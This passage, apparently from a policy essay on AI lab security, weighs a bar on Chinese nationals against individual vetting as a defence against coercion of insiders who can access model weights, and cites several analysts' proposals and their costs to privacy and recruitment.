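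The ranking matters most for proposals to keep some people out of the labs. Coxon favours background checks and possibly hiring restrictions like those in aerospace. He told Bet-David he thought a bar on Chinese citizens would probably happen, though it would be a little sad because they are his friends.

Analysts who rank coercion highest have the least reason to support a bar on Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris say that the Chinese state also presses American citizens who have family or property in China, and the bar would leave those employees in place. In the earlier example of a lab where 200 people can open the weights, 40 came from China and 28 of them had close relatives there. Suppose that half of those with close relatives in China, and half of those without, are still Chinese nationals. The bar would remove 20 people, including six with no close relatives in China, and leave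 14 who do have them. The state might need to coerce only one of those 14, and the lab would have lost a tenth of the people who can open the weights.

The bar would work somewhat better against willing insiders who hope to return to China, because Chinese citizens may find it easier to go back. It would do nothing about distillation, and it would not have applied to Huang, who is a US citizen.

Harris and Harris propose vetting instead of exclusion. They want better security clearances and an expansion of the Limited Access Authorization, which lets US national laboratories employ foreigners on some sensitive work. They would also accept surveillance of staff, checks on personal phones and questions about where relatives live, though they admit that these measures invade privacy and slow research. Aschenbrenner would go further and reduce employees' freedom to leave. Such measures would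 be easier to justify if threats were common or a theft could decide who gets superintelligence, but they look excessive if most losses come from distillation.

Others hope to get most of the protection with less harm to recruitment. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that vetting based on individual risk would let labs keep recruiting the world's best researchers. Lohn wants visas and a welcoming climate that undercut China's efforts to draw researchers back. A lab that asked everyone about relatives under a coercive government would treat an engineer from Ohio with in-laws in Moscow the same way as a colleague from Shanghai. Whether the colleague from Shanghai answered truthfully would depend on what had happened to others who disclosed such relatives.
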